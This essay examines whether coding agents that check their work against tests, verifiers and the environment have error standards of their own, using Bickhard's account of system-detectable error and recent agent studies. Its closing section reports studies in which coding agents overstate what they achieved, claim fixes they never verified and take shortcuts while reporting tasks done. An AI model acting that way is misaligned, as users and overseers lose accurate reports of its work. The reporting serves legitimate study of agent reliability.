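# Whether AI agents that check their work against tests, verifiers and the environment have norms of their own

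## How AI agents check their work, and what is in dispute

A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands. It does much of its work by running a project's tests and using the error messages to change the code until the tests pass. Developers also train the underlying models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. This checking raises an old philosophical question in a new case, namely whether an agent's wrong code is wrong only by a standard that developers and users hold, or also wrong for the agent itself. The answer bears on whether an agent's internal states mean anything to the agent, or only to the people who interpret them.

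### A function that returns the wrong median

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write `median(xs)`, a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The agent's first version sorts the list and returns the element in the middle:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return s[n // 2]
```

The expression `n // 2` halves the length and drops any remainder, and Python counts positions from zero. For [5, 1, 3] the sorted list is [1, 3, 5], the position is 1, and the function correctly returns 3. For [1, 2, 3, 4] the position is 2, and the function again returns 3. But for a list of even length, the usual definition of the median is the mean of the two middle values, which here is 2.5. The project contains a test that compares `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` with 2.5. The agent runs the test, which fails and shows the expected 2.5 beside the actual 3. The agent then adds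 a branch that averages the two middle values when `n` is even and reruns the test, which passes.

The agent's first version gives the right answer for every list of odd length, and for any even-length list whose two middle values are equal. For other lists of numbers, it returns the larger of the two middle values, which `median_high` in Python's statistics module does on purpose. So the code alone doesn't make 3 a mistake. The standard has to come from somewhere else, and the dispute is about whose standard it is.

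### How correctness reaches the model

The failed test reached the model as in-context feedback, which is text the model reads while it works, such as a test result or an error message. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a code agent as a language model in a loop of actions and observations. The model issues a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the output is added to the text from which the model produces its next step. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. The line with 2.5 and 3 in it changes what the model writes next only because it is now part of that text. In a new session without that line, the model may well produce the same faulty draft again.

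Developers rely on this loop every day. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) told the agent to "Run the build and fix the errors" and went to a meeting. The agent also usually decides when to stop. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), current agents keep running build systems and test frameworks until they consider the task complete.

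Training separately shapes the agent before the developer uses it. This training depends on a verifier, a program or procedure that marks an output as passing or failing. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples. A verifiable reward is a training score that a verifier computes, whereas older methods used human judgement or a model trained to predict it. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version for mathematics, in which the score is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

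A verifier for code takes more work to build. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) starts with a real pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that the project accepted. An automated pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it, restores the project's broken state, and wraps the tests in a script whose pass or fail result becomes the reward. The team accepts a script only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. For the median task, a script would have to reject the first draft and accept the version that averages.

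The score then changes the model through a rule called the policy gradient. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, slightly abbreviated, it reads:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

- θ is the full set of the model's weights, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to them: the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest.
- x is the prompt, here the request for a median function. The trainers draw it from a collection of prompts.
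- y is the whole response that the model generates.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives to the response y when the prompt is x.
- r(x, y) is the verifier's score for that response.
- b(x) is a baseline, a reference score for the prompt. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy.
- E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the model samples for them.
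- J(θ) is the average score that the model earns with weights θ, the quantity that training tries to raise.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the median task and one passes, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The baseline is often the group's average, here 0.25. The passing program then gets a multiplier of 0.75, and the update adjusts the weights to make it more probable. Each failing program gets −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all four attempts fail, every multiplier is zero, and this term of the update leaves the weights unchanged.

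The score r appears in this rule only as a multiplier, and the model doesn't take it as an input when computing its probabilities. Liu and colleagues explain that the model's state at each step consists of the prompt and the part of the response written so far. The training program computes the 0 after the response is finished and uses it to adjust the weights, but ordinarily doesn't include it in any text the model reads, so the model that wrote the bad median isn't told that it failed. The update produces a slightly different model that is less likely to write that median.

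In-context feedback and training rewards are easy to confuse because both can occur in the same training run. When developers train a model to use tools, as in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the verifier gives one score at the end for the whole sequence of steps. During that sequence, an agent could read in a failure message that its function returned 3, fix the function and carry on. The model would have the failure message in its context but not the final score, which alone would enter the policy gradient.

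A third channel is the checks that a model writes or computes for itself. Chen and colleagues measured how often six models from late 2025 wrote their own tests on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, when the prompt only recommended testing edge cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 2.4%, yet they solved similar shares, 74.4% and 71.8%. The researchers then reran four of the models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An agent's habit of writing tests is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that its checks do much to correct it.

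Those test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a condition. The assertion `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` fixes a standard in advance. If the function wrongly returns 3, `print(median([1, 2, 3, 4]))` only displays that value, and the model has to compare it with what it has learned about medians. With only the print statement, the file contains no standard for the result, so if the agent has one, it is in the weights. An agent's assertions can also be wrong. If it has the wrong definition of a median, it could write 3 as the expected value and pass its own test, and Chen and colleagues warn that such mistaken expectations can misdirect a repair.

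A model can also check an answer by going over it again in its own reasoning, without running anything. It might notice, for example, that the list has two middle numbers, 2 and 3. Liu and colleagues train this self-verification directly. Their model grades its own solutions, and the training program rewards it when its grade matches the verifier's. So even a check that happens wholly inside the model can get its standard from an outside program.

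### Conforming to a norm, being judged by one and having one

A norm here is a standard by which a system's behavior counts as correct or incorrect. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the word about as broadly, for any non-arbitrary standard of correctness or of better or worse performance. Behavior can fit a pattern without being subject to a norm. A planet reliably keeps to its orbit, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow one (Barandiaran and Egbert 2013, *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*).

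If a wooden ruler shrinks so that its 30-centimetre mark sits at 29.8 centimetres, a carpenter who cuts a shelf by it will find that the shelf doesn't fit and judge the ruler to be wrong. Nothing in the ruler registers the error, and the ruler still works for someone who only wants to draw a straight line. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that whether a robot, car or coffee machine counts as broken likewise depends on the designer's specifications or the user's purposes, not on any intrinsic property of the machine. The ruler is subject to a derived norm, which holds for a system only because someone else uses or judges the system by it. An intrinsic norm, or a norm of the system's own, would hold whether or not an observer, user or designer applied it. Barandiaran and Egbert find such norms in organisms, whose activity keeps them in existence. For example, a bacterium that doesn't move up a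 sugar gradient fails by a norm of its own, whether or not anyone observes it.

A thermostat is a harder case than a ruler because it registers a deviation and acts to remove it. It compares the temperature with a set-point and turns the heating on when the reading falls too low. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two easily confused questions: whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the system or from outside. On their account, controllers with a set-point continuously evaluate themselves, but somebody else chooses the target.

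Another limit of a simple thermostat is that it can register that a room is too cold but not that its own reading is mistaken. Suppose its sensor reads two degrees too warm. With the dial at 20, the room stays at 18 and the thermostat detects no deviation. A person in the room is cold and can tell that the thermostat is wrong.

The median agent resembles the thermostat in that someone else set its target, the 2.5 in the test, and the agent worked to remove the difference between that number and its own. Unlike a thermostat, it can also read the test, look up the definition of a median, or conclude that the developer made a mistake and meant `median_high`. The dispute is over whether such abilities give the agent a norm of its own or only a more elaborate way of meeting other people's norms.

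### The question and four answers to it

When a coding agent's `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3, that is an error for the developer who wanted 2.5, but it is disputed whether it is also an error for the agent. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, proposed a test for this kind of question before language-model agents existed. The test, in *Robots and Representations*, is whether the system itself, and not just a user, designer or observer, can detect that it is wrong. Few authors have explicitly applied this condition to language-model agents, so what it implies for coding agents is mostly inferred, and four positions are open.

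One view is that an agent already detects its own errors if it acts and gets a result other than the one it had prepared for. Bickhard claims this for moderately complex robots. Applying it to an agent that runs its code and sees it fail is an inference from his argument.

A rival view holds that a system has norms of its own only if it must keep acting to stay in existence and can fail to do so. Barandiaran and Egbert defend this view for living things, and *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to ChatGPT, whose training objective it calls "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". Bickhard partly shares this view, since *The interactivist model* (2008) gives a thermodynamic account of how norms arise.

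Others appeal to the system's history. They hold that if learning preserved a behaviour because of its effects, the behaviour's purpose is to produce those effects, and the system can succeed or fail at doing so. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, the kind of training that the policy gradient carries out, can give a system goals in this way, but that learning only to predict the next word cannot.

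The remaining position is that the standard an agent uses belongs to its designers, however skilfully the agent applies it. Rafiee and Sutton grant that reinforcement learning builds evaluation into an agent's activity, but hold that the criteria stay external, in the reward function. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, holding that people confer normative standing within their own practices and that no capacity of the machine could supply it.

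## What it takes for an error to be an error for the system itself

Bickhard devised his condition for theories of representation, which try to explain how a state inside an animal or a machine can be about something outside it. These theories have to allow for such a state to be wrong. A frog that snaps at a pebble, for example, seems to have taken the pebble for a fly. Most philosophers who discuss such cases have asked what makes this a mistake. In *Interaction and Representation* (1999), Bickhard thinks they should also ask whether the frog could ever find out that it was mistaken.

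Bickhard writes elsewhere that a system need only be able to detect its errors "fallibly and occasionally", so the frog doesn't have to catch every mistake. But a system that could never detect its errors couldn't correct what it was doing or learn from its mistakes. Animals and people clearly do both, so he regards any theory of representation that makes error detection impossible as refuted.

### Errors that only an observer could establish

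The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, as smoke occurs with fire. This theory has trouble explaining any kind of error, because a state represents the outside thing correctly when the link between them holds and doesn't represent it at all when the link fails. Bickhard points out in *Function, Anticipation, Representation* that a theory also needs to allow a third possibility, a representation that exists but is false.

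The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended a causal theory of mental content, proposed a way to identify misrepresentation. Suppose that cows usually activate a state COW in someone's head, and that one dark night a horse activates it too. COW could mean "cow", in which case it misrepresents the horse, or it could mean "cow or horse on a dark night", in which case it was right both times. For Fodor, the horse case is an error because horses activate COW only as a result of cows doing so, while cows would activate it even if horses never did.

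Bickhard objects that the person with COW in her head couldn't use any of this. To check the dependence, she would have to identify cows, horses and activations of COW separately, and work out what would have happened if one of the links had been missing. An observer who already knows what cows and horses are could do that, but the person herself relies on COW to tell whether an animal is a cow.

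Bickhard also has a counterexample to the claim that one-way dependence is enough for misrepresentation. A transmitter molecule docks on a receptor on a cell's surface and triggers activity inside the cell, which evolution has adapted to that signal. A poison molecule that mimics the transmitter docks on the same receptor and triggers the same activity. The poison works only because the transmitter does, whereas the transmitter would work if the poison had never existed, so the case has the one-way dependence that Fodor asks for. Yet Bickhard denies that the cell has mistaken one molecule for the other, because it represents neither. At most, something has gone wrong in how the cell functions. The example is effective against the claim, but it leaves open whether one-way dependence together with some further condition would be enough.

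Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske appeal to history instead. For Millikan, the frog's detector is for flies because detecting flies led evolution to preserve such detectors. Bickhard grants that this makes error easy to define, because the past settles what the state should represent and the thing now in front of the frog may be something else. But the frog knows nothing about how its detector evolved, so it can't compare that history with a pebble in front of it. Dretske relies on what an individual animal has learned. Bickhard similarly replies that the animal has no access to the correlation between its internal state and the outside world, so only someone who can see both could use that correlation to judge the state wrong.

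Fodor himself saw that frogs and people differ here. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality* (2024), quote a passage in which he compares the frog with Macbeth, who sometimes starts at a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth can recover from his mistake, but a frog, according to Fodor, has no way of telling flies from metal pellets.

Bickhard finds an old sceptical argument behind all these cases. To learn whether one of her representations is true, a person would have to compare it with the world. But she has access to the world only through her representations, so she would be checking them against themselves. Bickhard agrees that nobody can step outside her representations to make the comparison, so he describes a kind of error that a system can detect without doing so.

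### How an interaction can falsify an indication

Bickhard starts with how an animal chooses what to do. A frog near a fly could flick out its tongue and eat. If it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it could jump into the water. To select one of these, the frog needs something in it that marks each as available and indicates how each would end. His proposal uses pointers, which in programming are stored values that give the location of something else in memory. With a pointer, one process can find and start another without containing any description of what the other does. Applied to the frog, and with letters added for the internal states, the mechanism works as follows:

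1. Light from the surroundings leads the frog's visual system into some internal state, A. In practice A usually comes about when there is a fly within reach.
2. Because the frog is in A, it sets up a pointer to the subsystem that would flick the tongue and swallow. This marks the interaction as available but doesn't start it.
3. Further pointers connect that subsystem with the internal states in which the interaction should end. Suppose there is only one, E, which normally follows eating.
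4. The frog selects among the available interactions by the end states indicated for them.
5. If it selects the tongue flick, the subsystem runs. How the interaction goes depends partly on the subsystem and partly on what is out there.
6. The frog enters E or it doesn't. Either result is a fact about the frog's own processing and can influence what it does next.

Bickhard offers the pointers only as an illustration and warns that computer architecture is a misleading model in other respects. An organism can do without pointers. When a simple organism starts an activity, it is already prepared for the activity to go a certain way. If events go beyond what it is prepared for, they falsify the anticipation "for the organism itself".

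The end state has to be internal, or the explanation would be circular. If the frog's indication were that a fly would end up in its stomach, the frog would need some way of representing flies and stomachs, and Bickhard would be explaining representation by assuming it. A pointer can pick out a state of the frog's own processing without representing anything, and the frog can enter that state without a description of it.

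This account still involves the world, because the tongue flick leads to E only if the surroundings contain something that the frog can catch and eat. The indication presupposes this condition, although nothing in the frog represents it explicitly. If the frog flicks its tongue and doesn't reach E, at least one of the indication's presuppositions was false. The frog finds this error about its surroundings by comparing the state it indicated with the state it entered, both of which are its own. It doesn't need to compare a picture of its surroundings with the surroundings themselves.

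The frog doesn't learn which presupposition failed. The fly may have moved, or the target may have been a pebble. The mechanism also misses some things an observer would call mistakes, because a system can detect only errors that affect whether the outcomes it anticipates occur. On Bickhard's account, the frog represents an opportunity for flicking its tongue and eating, not the fly as such. If swallowing a metal pellet puts the frog into E just as a fly would, no indication has failed, so the frog has nothing to detect. Bielecka and Miłkowski allow that, if Fodor is right about frogs, they may be unable to detect failure in the things they snap at.

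### Why a detector cannot be wrong by itself

The frog enters state A in some surroundings and not in others, which separates those surroundings into two groups. Bickhard calls this differentiation and doesn't count it as representation. Either a fly or a pebble can put the frog in A, and being in A isn't false in either case. Something can be false only once A has led the frog to set up an indication of what it could do next and what would result.

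Bickhard says the same of the neural networks of the 1990s, which learned to sort input patterns into classes. An observer can say that such a network has misclassified a picture, but in Bickhard's view the network doesn't represent anything as the source of its inputs, so nothing it does can be false for the network itself. It could still be useful as the detector in a larger system that acts.

This is why he holds that only anticipations can be falsified. Theories based on correlation or history trace a state back to whatever produced it, and the system has no independent access to that source. An anticipation concerns something the system itself will go through, so acting on it can show that it was false.

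A system that can only select among interactions may respond to failure by trying again or switching to another, but it can't create a new one. Bickhard's simplest learner also changes its own organisation, because failure destabilises the processes that led to it and success stabilises the ones that worked. A frog of this kind might eventually stop setting up the tongue-flick pointer whenever it is in A. If nothing in a system could register failure, Bickhard argues, whatever looked like learning would have to be there already, put there by design or by some earlier process.

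This shows that failures must make some difference to a system that learns from them. It's less clear that the system must detect that something it represented was false. Training by policy gradient, for example, makes a failing program less probable even though the model that wrote it never receives the score as input. The model has then changed because of a failure it didn't detect, although one could say that a larger system that includes the training program did detect it. We therefore can't tell whether the condition is met until we decide what counts as the system.

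A similar problem arises with perception. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that Bickhard's condition is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that theorists have proposed to explain visual illusions. For example, a straight stick half in water looks bent, even to someone who knows it is straight. If the visual system can't detect this error, Bickhard's condition seems to imply that the visual system doesn't represent the stick as bent for itself. A defender could answer that the relevant system is the whole person, who can run a hand along the stick and feel that it's straight. That answer saves the condition for people but gives up representations that belong to the visual system alone.

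### Detecting a mismatch and having a standard

When a frog points to E but ends up in some other state, two of its own states don't match. Calling that mismatch an error is a further claim, and Bickhard's criticism of the philosopher Robert Cummins shows why that claim needs its own support.

Cummins describes a toy car with a slot for a grooved card. A peg in the car follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the shape of a maze, the car gets through the maze, and Cummins takes the card to represent the maze because the two share a structure. Bickhard considers a different goal, in which the car should hit the wall at a certain point. The same card is then wrong, though neither the card nor the car has changed. Whatever the car does, somebody could count it as meeting "the" goal.

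Suppose someone adds a sensor that compares the car's turns with the groove and switches on a lamp when they differ. The car would then detect a mismatch, but the lamp wouldn't show whether leaving the groove was a failure. For someone who wanted the car to hit the wall, it might be a success. So the two questions that Rafiee and Sutton separate for controllers apply to any system that seems to correct itself: whether it detects a mismatch, and where the standard that makes the mismatch an error comes from.

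Whether a system detects an error and whether the standard is its own are separate questions. The thermostat detects a mismatch, but a person chose its set-point. If Bickhard is right about functions, the activity that the poison triggers can be bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching, yet nothing in the cell detects that the wrong molecule has docked.

Bickhard answers the second question, although his term "system-detectable error" refers only to detection. He treats representational error as a kind of functional error, so he needs an account of what it is for a process to serve a function. He bases function on the contribution a process makes now to keeping the system in existence. This connects his account with recursive self-maintenance, in which a system switches between activities so as to stay in existence. He doesn't derive function from people, because a function like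 a car's carrying passengers is only a derived norm, and borrowing norms from people would leave unexplained how anything came to have norms in the first place. He also doesn't derive it from evolutionary history, because a system can't consult its history to find out that something in it has failed.

So a machine could go through all six steps with end states its designers had picked, and the steps alone wouldn't show that the resulting errors were its own. Likewise, even if reading the median function's failed test counts as detecting a mismatch between 3 and 2.5, that doesn't explain why 2.5 should be a standard for the agent.

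### Error as incoherence among representations

In arguing against Millikan, Bickhard assumes that a system can detect an error only by consulting whatever makes it an error. That assumption is open to doubt. A banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, but a shop assistant can detect one by the feel of the paper without knowing who printed it. Perhaps a frog or a person could likewise detect a misrepresentation by some sign, even if it counts as a misrepresentation because of history.

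The philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski give an account of this kind. They agree with Bickhard that detecting error matters to representation, but in their 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a system detects error by checking whether its representations are coherent with one another. Biological functions help determine what the representations are about. The check itself is purely computational, so a system could find that two of its states conflict without first interpreting them. This is meant to avoid the circularity that worries Bickhard.

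Not every discrepancy that a system responds to is an error for the system itself. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. It responds to departures from the set speed but doesn't check whether its own reading of the speed is accurate, so Bielecka and Miłkowski call this kind of detection non-semantic. A more advanced controller could compare two or more independent speed indicators, and a disagreement would be evidence that at least one was inaccurate. Similarly, a thermostat that reads two degrees too warm could detect a fault by comparing its reading with a second sensor's. In a room at 18 degrees, the first sensor would read 20 and the second 18.

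If both sensors read two degrees too warm, however, they agree and the fault stays hidden. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on an earlier book by Bielecka, discusses apparent cases in which a system makes its representations more coherent but ends up with false ones. It concludes that coherence can still be a basis for what it calls "epistemic hygiene" despite these cases. That may well be right as advice for revising representations, but a perfectly coherent set can still be wrong without giving the system any internal sign of the error.

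The world matters here on Bickhard's account because the environment helps determine how an interaction ends. His account and the coherence account often describe the same event in different terms. Bielecka and Miłkowski imagine a student, Alice, who goes to her usual stop for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the service was cancelled the day before. Suppose she is still there at 9:40. For Bickhard, the error is her failed anticipation that waiting would end with her getting on the bus. On the coherence account, her memory of a 9:05 bus conflicts with what she sees. The accounts differ more if Alice reads about the cancellation at home. The conflict between her memory and the notice is then enough for an error on the coherence account, but Bickhard has to find an interaction whose outcome she had wrongly anticipated.

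Bielecka, in *What is Misrepresentation?* (2025), requires more of an account than Bickhard does. She thinks a satisfactory one should explain how a system can tell both that it has made an error and what kind of error it is. The frog can learn from a failed interaction only that something it presupposed was false. But a conflict between two speed indicators doesn't show which one is faulty either, so coherence checking would need further evidence to meet her requirement.

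In machine learning, training computes a discrepancy between expected and actual values, but Bielecka and Miłkowski say that this alone doesn't make the trained network's states representations. Many networks no longer change once they are trained and in use, and often they no longer detect discrepancies at all. Bielecka and Miłkowski think a network that kept updating its values might track its own accuracy. A coding agent falls somewhere between these cases, since its weights stay fixed during a session but it can read a failed test in its context.

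The coherence account also needs a source for its standard. Piekarski (2020), in *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego*, traces the norms in Bielecka's version to teleosemantics, a family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain what a state represents by its function. He argues that these theories face two problems, which he calls attribution and the observer. He still defends her account, but thinks it needs the further claim that the norms belong to the mechanisms themselves and the constraints their environment places on them.

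## The view that an agent acting on feedback already detects its own errors

Bickhard thought that some machines already met his condition. His 1998 conference paper *Robots and Representations* argues that moderately complex robots have representations that can be true or false for the robots themselves, not only for their users and designers. His reason is that a robot's outputs change its surroundings, which then affect its next inputs, whereas the AI programs and neural networks he criticises only process an input and perhaps produce an output. A robot can therefore be set up for a certain result, act, and get a different one.

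A coding agent also works in such a loop. Its environment is a file system and other programs, but the 1998 argument doesn't depend on a robot having wheels or arms. The paper also doesn't require a robot to keep itself in existence, although Bickhard's thermodynamic account of norms does. Extending his 1998 argument to language-model agents is an inference, but it gives the strongest case for saying that they detect their own errors.

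### The failed test and the missing file

The six steps of the frog example carry over to the median function as follows:

1. The model reads the developer's request, the file and its own first draft. This puts its processing into a state that a different request or file wouldn't have produced.
2. In that state, the model gives a high probability to a command that runs the tests. The command names the program to start, much as a pointer would, without describing how that program works.
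3. The state also indicates how the run will end, namely with a pass. The model may have written "this should work now", or the indication may be implicit in its processing.
4. The model selects the test command because of the result indicated for it.
5. The surrounding software runs the test. The result depends on the draft, on Python and on the 2.5 in the test.
6. The output enters the model's context. Reading that the test expected 2.5 and got 3 puts the model into a different state from the one a pass would have produced, and it edits the function instead of finishing.

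The test output comes from outside the model, but the state the model enters on reading it is internal, as Bickhard's account requires. Nobody disputes that the agent runs the test and reacts to the result, but the indication in step 3 and its influence on the choice in step 4 are doubtful.

Now suppose the developer wants the median of a list of prices, and the agent runs a script on `data/prices.csv`. The operating system returns "No such file or directory". The agent's command presupposed that the file was there, and it wasn't. Bickhard also allows indications to depend on one another, so that reaching one outcome makes a further interaction possible. Here, reading the file would have let the agent calculate the median, which would have let it write a report. The agent can do neither until it lists the folder and finds, say, `price_data.csv`.

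The missing file is a better case for the agent than the median test. The first draft of the median function ran without an error and returned 3, so if the developer hadn't written a test, nothing would have stopped the agent from accepting it. When the file is missing, the command fails without anyone having to judge the agent's work. People designed the file system and worded the error message, but the agent still can't get the prices from a file that doesn't exist.

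Even so, the message is an error only if the agent anticipated something else. If the agent had just deleted the file and wanted to confirm that it was gone, it would anticipate "No such file or directory". An agent can also anticipate a failed test. Programmers often write a test that reproduces a bug and check that it fails before they fix the bug. If an agent does this with the first draft of the median function and anticipates a failure, the failure confirms what it anticipated, although the function is still wrong by the developer's standard. So Bickhard's mechanism detects false anticipations, and it detects faulty code only when the agent anticipated that the code would work.

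### Whether the agent anticipates a result

The repair may have a much simpler explanation. Programmers' records often contain a line with the word "FAILED" followed by a change to the code. A model trained on such text could learn to change code after seeing such a line, and it would then repair the median function without having anticipated anything. In Bickhard's terms, it would have differentiated a failing output from a passing one without finding anything to be false.

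Bickhard argues against this explanation that, in the general case, a robot can select its actions only by their anticipated consequences. But training by policy gradient changes the probabilities of actions directly, so a command can become probable in some situation simply because it earned a reward there before. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that agents able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a model of how their environment responds. That gives Bickhard some support, but an agent could have learned such a model without comparing any particular result with one it had anticipated.

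Models can predict results when asked. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained a language model called Code World Model on records of Python programs that list the variables' values after each line, and on 3 million sessions of agents working on software projects. From those sessions, the model learned to predict many of the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions. On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, it gave the correct output for a particular input 66.6% of the time when it answered directly and 94.3% when it reasoned first. Predicting everything a larger program prints is harder. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model predicted the terminal output of machine-learning programs before they ran, and its predictions agreed with the real output 59.4% of the time, or 62.8% when it also had to predict some further details of the run.

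An agent might be able to predict outputs on request and still not do so while it works. One example in *CWM* is closer to what Bickhard needs. The model had to write a program that checks whether the number of characters between any two identical letters in a string is always even. Before running its draft, the model wrote down some test strings with the answers it expected, such as YES for "abba" and NO for "aabba". It then ran the program, compared the outputs with its list and concluded that they all matched. It hadn't been trained directly to do this. The model stated its anticipations in advance, and the run could have falsified them.

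Actually running a program matters because a model that only predicts what the program will do can go wrong without any sign of it. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) had Code World Model trace programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times. Most of its errors began when it wrote down a command that wasn't in the program, and it then continued from the wrong values. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles. This fits Bickhard's view that detecting error requires interaction, not just internal processing, although a model may also find some mistakes by rereading its own reasoning.

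*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides the most direct evidence about agents at work. The researchers gave a model extra training in predicting how terminals, search engines and other environments respond. They then examined its written reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and compared each prediction of what the environment would return next with what came back. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time before the extra training and 78.3% after it. The wrong predictions are the ones that matter for Bickhard's condition, because in those turns the agent had stated an anticipation and then received a result that contradicted it. But the figures cover only turns with an explicit prediction, so they don't measure how often the agent anticipated anything.

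The team also gives an example in which a prediction changed what the agent did. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server, Postfix, kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the extra training, the model wrongly predicted that routing the address to the mailing-list program would be enough, because Postfix would check the recipient only afterwards. It went back and forth between routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address before looking at the routing, so it added the address to the server's list of known recipients, and the tests passed. In the second run, the agent seems to have chosen its action based on the result it anticipated. In the first, it kept failing without finding out which presupposition was false, as can happen to the frog.

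There is also evidence that prediction and action can come apart. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model to predict what it would observe after each action in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They rewarded one version for matching the true next observation and another for matching an observation from a different point in the game. A third version got its rewards by coin flip. The researchers then measured how well each version predicted the game and how often it completed a task in a single attempt, choosing from a list of permitted actions:

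| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% |

The model trained on mismatched observations became much worse at predicting the game, yet it completed three times as many tasks as the untrained model and almost as many as the version trained on true observations. In one run, it was holding an apple in front of an open microwave and reasoned that heating the apple there wouldn't work. It tried anyway, and the apple was heated. The model's anticipation was false, but the model hadn't used it to choose the action.

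*CWM* reports a similar gap for code. In a comparison of smaller models, adding records of running programs to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software issues the models solved barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Agents anticipate results on some turns, and on a few of these the anticipation clearly guides the choice, but claiming this of every command an agent runs would be too strong. When an agent edits a median function after reading "FAILED", the edit alone doesn't show whether the agent had expected the test to pass. A prediction written before the run would be better evidence, especially if the agent then responded differently depending on whether the result matched it.

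### Failures that agents miss or misreport

Bickhard's condition requires only fallible and occasional detection, so an agent could miss most of its errors and still meet it. But if agents anticipated results in any detail, we might expect them to notice some faults that no test had pointed out. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents extend software in stages and scored each stage with hidden tests. After a stage that failed these tests, the agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of cases. The nine agents that used Claude Code made only 4% to 18% more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one.

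The agents never saw the results of the hidden tests, so they couldn't have ignored a failure message from them. An agent that has never run the median function on a list of even length is in the same position. The agents' own tests were a poor guide to the hidden ones. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agents' own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Agents sometimes finished a stage while their own tests were still failing. Among attempts at the same stage, those that ended on a failed self-test passed the hidden tests 47.9% of the time, against 52.9% for those that ended on a pass. With tests this unreliable, stopping after a failure might sometimes be reasonable and not a sign that the agent disregards errors.

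*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models. Of the requests they got wrong at the first attempt, 59% followed a clean run in which the agent's last check showed no sign of an error, with a range from 47% to 77% between models. Sometimes this happens because the agent's anticipation and its code contain the same mistake, such as a wrong definition of a median.

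Agents also claim successes that they haven't established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the agent had achieved.

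In one of these sessions, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent changed the code and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After the user complained, the agent found that its routine was discarding every database command, because each began with a comment. The agent had stated what its change would do, but the user, not the agent, tested that statement. On Bickhard's account, the statement could be falsified, but the agent hadn't yet detected the error.

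An agent can also give a false report about a failure it detected, so these figures don't measure how often detection failed. Some kinds of false report also seem to be rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small projects that each contained a tempting shortcut. Over 12 runs each, most combinations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice.

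### Whether the message means anything to the agent

Someone might grant that the agent reacts to a failed test but deny that the failure means anything to it. "FAILED" is an English word that a testing program's developers chose for human readers. On this objection, the agent only passes on a verdict that it doesn't understand.

Bickhard can answer this, because his account doesn't require a system to represent where its inputs come from. He says that people can represent the sources of some of their inputs but flatworms can't, and he thinks primitive representation doesn't require this ability. An input only has to put the system into one internal state or another. If the testing program printed one meaningless string for a pass and another for a failure, an agent that had learned which string to anticipate from working code could still find that its anticipation was false.

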